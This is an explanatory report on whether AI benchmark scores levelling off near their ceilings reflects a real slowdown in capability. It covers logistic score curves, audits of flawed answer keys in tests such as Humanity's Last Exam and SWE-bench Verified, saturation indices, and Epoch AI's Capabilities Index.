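# Whether saturating AI benchmarks signal saturating AI capabilities

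## Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve even when capability rises steadily

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be physics questions, competition mathematics problems, or bugs in real software that the model has to fix, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Developers publish scores with almost every model release, and outsiders use them to judge how fast frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are improving.

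Over time, the best score on a benchmark tends to trace an S-curve, or sigmoid. It stays near zero, climbs steeply, and then levels off near the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice, which is often below 100% because answer keys contain errors. Many well-known benchmarks have reached this upper plateau. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, includes among them GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many other classic reasoning tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

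Some people infer from such figures that AI systems are running out of room to improve, while others infer that the tests are becoming unable to measure further improvement. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly survey, leans towards the second view. It says that models improved rapidly in 2025 and outpaced the evaluations meant to track their progress.

### Saturation, stagnation and three readings of a flat score

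*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are close to the ceiling and so similar that the differences are statistically meaningless. If the scores are that similar but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, since models can outscore people on a test and still differ measurably from one another.

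"Alike" here means that the gap between the best and the fifth-best model is no larger than sampling error would produce. A model that answers a fraction s of n questions correctly has a score with a standard error of roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). Two models near 90% on a test of 100 questions each have a standard error of three percentage points, so a four-point gap between them could easily be sampling error. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller number so that very large tests do not dominate their comparison. The ceiling is harder to determine because nobody knows it in advance for most benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score observed so far as a stand-in, but concede that this often blurs the line between saturation and stagnation.

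A flat top score can mean at least three things. The models may be able to do nearly everything on the test, and may still be getting better at things that are not on it. The models may differ or be improving, but the test is too small, too noisy or too full of errors to show it. Or the models may have stopped improving. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) defend a milder claim than the third, that growth in capability has passed its inflection point, where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down.

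These interpretations can be hard to tell apart even with full access to the test and the models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, the best score rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. Software engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

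That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the ceiling would be near 84%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to it. But the ceiling isn't firm. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling the software's release notes. So the slow rise in scores probably came from both some real skill and exposure to the answers, under a limit set by the dataset's errors, and readers could have inferred little of this from the score alone.

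### The logistic formula

A simple formula shows why the flattening need not have anything to do with the models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, represent the score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, the underlying ability that the score should indicate and that nobody can observe directly. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The slope α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If nearly all of them are equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability turns most failures into successes. If they range from easy to very hard, α is small, and the score rises slowly. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is σ(0), or 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate C, D and α from published scores on dozens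 of benchmarks.

The formula sets no upper limit on C. Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach to put models on one scale of general capability, notes that the scale has no maximum. A benchmark score, however, can never gain more than 100 percentage points in total, so even if capability rises by the same amount every year, the score's yearly gains must eventually shrink towards zero. This holds for any score with an upper limit, whether or not the logistic function is the right curve.

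Under the logistic function, the score rises with capability at a rate of α·s·(1 − s), where s is the current score as a fraction. This rate peaks at a score of 50% and falls on both sides; at 99.5% it is about one fiftieth of its peak. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain-language companion to the paper, explains without algebra that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%, so the test can distinguish models only between those extremes.

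The formula needs a slight adjustment for real benchmarks. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep the maximum score below 100%, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The curve then runs between those two limits, and a model whose capability matches the difficulty (C = D) scores halfway between them. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, that model scores 60%.

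The exact shape of the curve is also an assumption. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits several curves to the record scores on individual benchmarks and compares them by AIC, a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). A straight line does best on two mathematics tests, narrowly on GSM8K (43.5 against 44.3 for the logistic) and clearly on MATH (36.0 against 43.5). This is only weak evidence against an S-curve, because the middle of an S is nearly straight and a line cannot continue past 100%, but it is a reason to be cautious about the precise bend of any one curve.

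### A worked example

Ho and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's model Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40 and that the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. In this illustration, capability starts at 1.40 and rises by exactly 0.55 every year. The illustration uses two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 5. The easier one has a difficulty of 2, and the harder one has a difficulty of 3.5.

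| Measurement | Capability C | Easier test (D = 2) | Harder test (D = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.40 | 5% | 0% |
| After 1 year | 1.95 | 44% | 0% |
| After 2 years | 2.50 | 92% | 1% |
| After 3 years | 3.05 | 99.5% | 10% |
| After 4 years | 3.60 | 99.97% | 62% |

Although capability rises in a straight line, scores on the easier test follow an S-curve, with yearly gains of about 39, 49, 7 and less than 0.5 percentage points. Someone who saw only those scores might well conclude that progress had collapsed after the second year. With these settings, the score takes about 1.6 years to go from 10% to 90%. If the slope of the curve relating score to capability were halved, the same climb would take 3.2 years, even though the models would be improving at the same rate.

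Now suppose capability stops rising after three years and stays at 3.05. The score on the easier test stays at 99.5% instead of rising to 99.97%. On a 500-question test, that is the difference between two or three wrong answers and, most likely, none, and a handful of errors in the answer key would hide it. On the harder test, the score stays at 10% instead of rising to 62%. A slowdown would also be visible on the harder test. If capability grew at half its former rate in the fourth year, the score would reach 29% there and 99.9% on the easier test.

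The curve from a single saturated test therefore cannot separate the three readings. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues more generally that slowing scores near 100% do not prove that AI progress is hitting a wall. They do not disprove it either. If capability had reached a limit, scores should also flatten on harder tests, well below the ceiling. Evidence for a halt would have to come from this kind of flattening, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

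A stalled score on a hard test would not settle the matter on its own, because noise or broken tasks can also cause a stall. A test that is far too hard can also hide progress. In the example, the harder test's score rises only from 0% to 1% over two years, while capability rises by 1.1 units. Better evidence would come from several tests with sound answer keys and a difficulty close to the models' current capability. Such tests still existed in the spring of 2026, after GPQA had saturated. In an informal experiment, Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. Repeated measurements on tests like this could show a halt in progress, which a single score cannot do.

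Coding offers a rough real-world counterpart to the invented pair. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months, which would be unlikely if coding ability had stopped improving. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, with some rejecting correct work and others accepting incomplete work, but faults present from the start cannot by themselves explain a 57-point rise. Exposure to the tasks in training could explain part of it, although OpenAI had earlier found much less exposure for SWE-Bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified.

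### Exponentials fitted to percentages

The opposite mistake is to extend the steep part of the S-curve upwards. In *The Shape of the Thing*, Mollick (2026) charts rising scores on four tests, including GPQA, as evidence of exponential improvement in AI. He does add that the rapid gains can continue only until the models reach the top possible score, but an exponential curve has no such limit.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post written in reply, extends Mollick's fitted curve for GDPval, where experts compare the work of AI with that of experienced professionals. The curve stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. By the summer, it would have implied that AI beat the professionals 110% of the time, which is impossible.

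The post is right about this, but then makes the first mistake itself by treating the levelling-off on GPQA as evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI". It raises the possibility of a ceiling effect but doesn't pursue it. A steady rise in capability produces a logistic curve in the score, so percentages approaching 100 could not show whether AI progress was exponential in early 2026.

The steep early rise in scores is no more reliable as evidence about capability than the late flattening. Far below 50%, the logistic function behaves almost exactly like an exponential, so a constant yearly gain in capability multiplies a low score by a nearly constant factor. In the example, the harder test goes from 0.7% to 9.5% in the third year, a factor of about 14. Extending that growth by one more year would give a forecast of 136%. The actual score is 62%, although capability rose by the same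 amount in both years.

A standard remedy for part of the problem is to convert the scores before fitting a curve to them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of how to predict missing benchmark scores, tries the logit, which is log(s/(100 − s)) for a score of s per cent. The logit undoes the logistic function and spreads out the scores that crowd together near 0 and 100. For the easier test in the example, the converted scores are −3, −0.25, 2.5, 5.25 and 8, which form a straight line again.

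The conversion works this well only because the invented scores are exact. On a real test of 500 questions, going from two wrong answers to one would count as three months of progress at the example's pace. Going from one wrong answer to none would count as infinite progress, so the study moves scores slightly away from 0 and 100 before converting them.

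## Studies of individual benchmarks: how they saturate and what a high score hides

Real benchmarks lack the exact scores and flawless answer keys of the two invented tests in the worked example. Their histories show how much the shape of a score curve depends on how people choose and grade the questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which left little room to compare them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder replacement, known as HLE. It has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, the humanities and other fields, written by experts to have short answers that a computer can check. The organisers came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, says HLE was built because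 tests such as MMLU and GPQA had stopped being informative.

Contributors had to test each question on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before submitting it. If the question had an exact answer, all the models had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these criteria and went to human reviewers.

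The first scores were low because the organisers had already removed nearly every question these models could answer. GPT-4o got about 3% and o1 less than 10%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this effect and attribute the remaining correct answers to inconsistency, since a model may fail a question once and get it right the next time. They also warn against treating small gains near zero as progress. The filter also affects comparisons with later models. A new model no better than GPT-4o, but with different weaknesses, would probably score higher because the organisers had not removed the questions it could answer.

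Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public leaderboard, showed three models above that mark, led by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%. Phan and colleagues had also stated in advance that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously, because research is open-ended. Their abstract called HLE the "final" closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The version that appeared in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), dropped the word "final".

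### Disputed answers

In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions and disputed many of the answers. Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper, estimating that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions and on about 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

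Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. But if every disputed answer on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were wrong, and models never gave the same wrong answers, the highest possible score would be about 85%.

The filter probably made this problem worse. When a question's official answer is wrong, models that give the right answer are marked wrong, so the question passes a filter designed to keep difficult questions. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Human review should have caught some of them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic re-check of the test, sorts the defects it found into faults in the question, the answer and the worked solution. Some questions omit a condition needed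 to solve them, and some answers give only part of what the question asks for.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced HLE in its Intelligence Index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organisations. Its description of methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original as a legacy test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on HLE-Diamond with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. These scores do not continue the earlier trend in HLE scores, because both the questions and the models have changed.

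HLE-Diamond also has separate scores for its 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Opus 5.5 and Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but only 58% and 50%, respectively, on knowledge. If reasoning scores approach their ceiling first, the total will start to flatten while models still have plenty of room to improve on knowledge. Someone who sees only the total could easily mistake this for a general slowdown.

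Other benchmarks have faults similar to HLE's. Akhtar and colleagues, whose definition of saturation appears above, found documented quality problems, such as wrong labels, leaked questions and unrepresentative data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. They cite SWE-bench Verified, which has tests that reject working code, as an example of a plateau that can come from grading rather than from a limit on what models can do. Epoch AI has begun to publish reviews of benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief*, its October newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), lists one newly reviewed benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", while four others did not provide enough information for a verdict.

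### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was nearly saturated little more than a year after its launch in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra has just arrived!* (Li Shuiqing, 2026), which took the figure from the model's release. OpenAI rounds it to 98%. Later that month the model solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

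The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI revised the problem set in between, but a revision could hardly account for a rise of more than 90 points. Scores may have climbed so quickly because the models improved rapidly, or because the problems are nearly equal in difficulty, which corresponds to a large slope α in the logistic formula. Either way, other tests are needed to measure whether mathematical ability continues to grow after September 2026. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes one such test, in which AI systems must prove or disprove 68 problems within a fixed budget. The problems are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI has them formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, so the test needs no answer key, although an error in translating a problem into Lean could still invalidate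 a result.

A near-perfect score can also depend on how the testers run the model. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, reports 62.7% for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score is for semi-private tasks with a standard harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages things like its notes. The benchmark is saturated according to OpenAI's figure, but ARC Prize's figure leaves more than a third of its range.

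### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

HLE and FrontierMath may not be typical, because they are famous partly for how hard they were. To look for general patterns, Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 model reports by major developers, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and narrowed the list to 60 text-only tests with clear scoring and enough published results. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each test's age, size, format and other properties.

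Their saturation index measures how tightly the top five models cluster:

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical (R = 0), 0.37 when they differ by one standard error, and 0.02 when they differ by two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

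The count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to calculate SE as if a test had only √n questions instead of n. HLE-Diamond, which was not in their sample, shows the effect. The eight points between its first and third models are about 3.7 ordinary standard errors, far too many to be sampling error. With √1,000, or about 32 questions, the same gap shrinks to 0.67 standard errors, and the index for the top three is 0.64, not far below the threshold for high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full n on their own sample, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. Since a larger n can only lower the index, the count of 29 saturated benchmarks could not have risen. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

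The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because its formula doesn't require high scores. Five models clustered at 40% can get the same index as five clustered at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that benchmarks have begun to separate models again after new techniques arrived.

In a regression that considered all the recorded properties together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests were more saturated and larger tests less so. The age trend is modest, with the share of saturated benchmarks rising from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five years, and it is not statistically significant when age is considered alone. The effect of size comes partly from the formula for the saturation index, which includes the number of questions and gives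 a larger test a lower index for the same gap between models. Large tests do have a real advantage, because more questions allow finer comparisons, but the formula made it almost certain that the regression would find one.

Akhtar and colleagues interpret the age effect as a result of exposure, with developers repeatedly optimising their models against the same fixed benchmark. Their data fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that capability keeps rising and models have had more time to catch up with older tests. They acknowledge that the study doesn't identify the cause. The two explanations have opposite implications for whether a high score is genuine.

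Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and conclude that hiding the questions is not enough. If exposure were the main problem, we would expect private benchmarks to saturate less, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks saturated at a rate of 25%, half the rate of public ones, two or more of the four would be saturated about a quarter of the time. The finding therefore supports little more than not relying on secrecy alone. Expert curation looked more promising, since tests written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, although Akhtar and colleagues still regard age as a possible confounder.

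### What near-perfect scores hide

An index based on scores cannot show whether models with the same score are equally capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this using the transcripts that models produce while working on a task. The researchers took benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity and separated out the easy questions, which the three best models from the previous six months had all answered correctly. They then tried to predict how capable newer models would prove on the harder questions, using those models' correct solutions to the easy ones. Because every solution they used was correct, scores on the easy questions could not help with the prediction.

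The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which came from the more capable model. Across 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, its squared error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline without transcripts. The baseline was weak because it assumed no progress, assigning every new model the average capability of the previous generation. A forecast that continued the recent trend might have narrowed the gap. Still, the transcripts contained information that the scores had lost. In coding, cybersecurity and science, hiding the models' reasoning from the judge roughly tripled or quadrupled the error, so the information was largely in how the models reached their answers.

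The method was less reliable further back in time. In mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. This failure matters because a sudden jump in capability is what one would want to detect after a benchmark has saturated.

Researchers at Google DeepMind looked instead for differences in how models fail on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. On single attempts, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. When a model had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat to solve a family, their average fell to 85.8%.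 GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Some drop is expected from arithmetic alone, because a family counts only if the model answers all four variants correctly on all four attempts. A model that made random mistakes 3% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, which suggests that mistakes cluster in particular families. Kelly and colleagues did find such a cluster, with 73% of all wrong answers involving visual perception.

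Changing the scoring rule also made the test informative again. If one success in four attempts is enough, the 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison all score between 98.5% and 100%. Under the strict rule, the same models range from 18.6% to 92.4% on the same tasks, so the near-perfect scores had hidden large differences between them.

As with HLE, selection affects the level of these scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, and they favoured prompts on which a failure would look absurd. The results therefore probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy tasks. Comparisons between models on the same prompts are less affected.

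### A limit of capability or an unmeasured part of it

The results of Humanity's First Exam mostly suggest that such failures reflect inconsistency, rather than a limit on capabilities that high scores on difficult tests conceal. The top five models solved every family when they had four attempts, so they had at least some ability to do each kind of task. Consistency is an important capability for anyone who wants to automate work, but most benchmarks don't measure it. The wide range of strict scores suggests that better models are more consistent. Visual perception is the least encouraging case, because extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text and symbolic tasks. It is unclear whether that weakness is persistent, because the exam dates from November 2026 and has no earlier scores for comparison.

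A theoretical argument for permanent limits comes from Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y before anyone has seen the input X, and I(X;Y) is the part of this uncertainty that the input removes. R* is 1 if the input fully determines Y, and below 1 if Y also depends on something missing from the input. No model, however large, can exceed R*, because processing an input cannot add information that the input lacks.

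Majumdar attributes the shortfall partly to missing context that somebody could supply, such as a patient's test results or the rest of a codebase, and partly to matters of taste, which have no fixed answer. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programming tasks have neither problem, so their ceiling is 100%. The same should apply to counting mugs in a clear picture. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that models cannot reach 100% on Humanity's First Exam, or on any benchmark with complete questions and correct answers.

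Majumdar's theory also covers errors that accumulate as a model writes its output piece by piece. These errors could matter in long, free-form texts whose distant parts depend on one another, but he also shows that occasional correction by a perfect checker can limit them. They matter little for short answers such as a number or a list of colours.

Majumdar applies Akhtar and colleagues' index to several kinds of benchmarks. The highly saturated mathematics tests have near-perfect top scores. On most writing tests, the leading models score close together, but the top scores are well below the maximum. He takes this as a sign of subjective judgement that no model can resolve. He may be right, but the index is high whenever scores are close together, even if better models later pull ahead. Only later results on the same writing tests could show whether scores have stopped rising permanently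 or temporarily.

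## Scales that join many benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index and its critics

Researchers have to join old tests to new ones to track progress for longer than any single benchmark allows. Epoch AI does this with its Benchmarking Hub, a public collection of test results. The organization runs some tests itself and takes other scores from benchmark makers, independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Developers may publish only favorable results, so Epoch AI relies partly on sources that report scores regardless of the outcome.

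### How Epoch AI joins the tests

Models scored on more than one test link those tests together. In data that Epoch AI published for three mathematics tests, Llama 2 70B, a model from July 2023, scores 70% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-5, from August 2025, has no GSM8K score there, but it scores 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-4 has scores for both, with 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Because GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 2 on GSM8K and far lower than GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME, all three models can go on one scale, even though Llama 2 and GPT-5 have neither of these tests in common.

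Ho and colleagues made such comparisons for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program adjusts every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together until the logistic formula from the first section fits the scores as closely as possible. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates finite when a model scores close to 0% or 100% on everything.

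The scores alone cannot determine where the scale's zero lies or how large its units are. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore anchor the scale to WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, by giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

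The frontier rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit used no release dates, so nothing in it forced the estimates to rise steadily over time. The estimates also predict individual scores fairly well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

### The public index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) presents these estimates in more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is worth about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. These are its published values for some prominent frontier models:

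| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Fable 5.2 holds the record as of November 2026. In Epoch AI's newsletter that month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note that it is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but caution that it is only one data point. The top score rose 24 points in the fifteen months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year.

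The values in the table come from different versions of the index, and each could be off by a few points. Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive, which can change a model's value even if its own benchmark scores have not changed. For example, Lee reported a value of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by late October the value was 169. The three-point difference equals about two months of progress at the recent pace of 19 points a year.

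In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives better-justified ranges for each model's score and estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

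### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for correct results. Epoch AI advises caution about values from before 2023, which are based on less data.

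Ho and colleagues found much the same break, with the pace of progress rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. On its own, this would be weak evidence, because their detection method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data where progress never sped up. The historical increase, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of their chosen threshold of two.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test, using four measures: the ECI; an index built from individual mathematics questions; an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2; and time horizons from the research organisation METR, which express capability as the length of task a model can complete. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. They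 then added another data point and repeated the process. To avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, they also ran the analysis on daily values interpolated between record-setting models.

Three of the four measures showed acceleration. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break in the trend.

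The three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

The choice of curves also limits what the report can show about a plateau. Five of the eight can only bend upwards, one is a straight line, and two have a break that could capture a sudden slowdown. None levels off gradually, so the report makes a good case against constant growth up to early 2026 but doesn't test an S-curve as an alternative.

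### What a plateau would look like

If capability stopped rising, new frontier models would get roughly the same ECI as their predecessors, even though some of the component tests still had room for higher scores. The trend has been 14 points a year, so after six months without progress the frontier would be 7 points below it. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro was about that wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. One low score would therefore be weak evidence of a halt, but several in a row would be hard to attribute to measurement error. If progress slowed to half its former pace, the frontier would take a year to fall 7 points below the trend.

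The index has no maximum, but it could still flatten while capability kept rising if all its component tests saturated, because the penalty in Ho and colleagues' fit would hold the estimates down. A flat ECI is good evidence of a plateau in capability only while frontier models still get a fair share of questions wrong on several tests. Epoch AI has a similar rule for its separate indices of single fields, such as mathematics, where a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two tests.

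The ECI values up to November 2026 show no sign of a plateau. The 44-point rise since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger evidence of continued progress than the frequent changes of leader. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 such changes since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, but more competition and more frequent releases could produce many changes even if progress were slow.

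### One number for many abilities

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Claude models do better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which relies on images. Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Lee broke down GPT-6 Astra's score by field and found 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If developers stopped improving at one kind of task and sped up at another, the combined index could hide both changes.

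*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measures how much a single number leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, a method borrowed from psychology, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, this sum accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% for people.

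Part of that agreement comes from time, because later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything. The share was still 77% after the study removed the linear time trend from each benchmark. That is good support for a single scale, at least on these five tests.

The study also reports that this general factor has weakened. On four of the tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released later. The paper interprets the decline as growing specialisation. But the last figure is based on only four models, and saturation could have produced much of the decline. When scores are all close to the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise, which isn't correlated across tests. Among all the models combined, the share on the same four tests never fell below 90%.

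Ho and colleagues also concede that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because these have few high scores and so most of their data lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve. Frontier models get their high values largely from hard tests, so their exact positions on the scale are less certain than those of older models.

### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains

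Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that the data cannot establish this. The size of the steps depends on the link function, the formula that converts a difference between capability and difficulty into a score.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability under the logistic function, and a rise from 88% to 98% counts as almost two. If scores rose in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, the second gain would be less than half the size of the first. As Lewis points out, Ho and colleagues also tried a straight-line version, and it fitted their data about equally well (R² = 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic).

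He considers this a minor problem by itself, because ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, and the overall picture would change little. The problem matters more when few models have taken both of the tests being compared. In Epoch AI's data for the three mathematics tests, only five models took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. The estimated distance between those two tests therefore depends heavily on the ends of the curve, where the candidate functions differ most, although other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty reduce this dependence.

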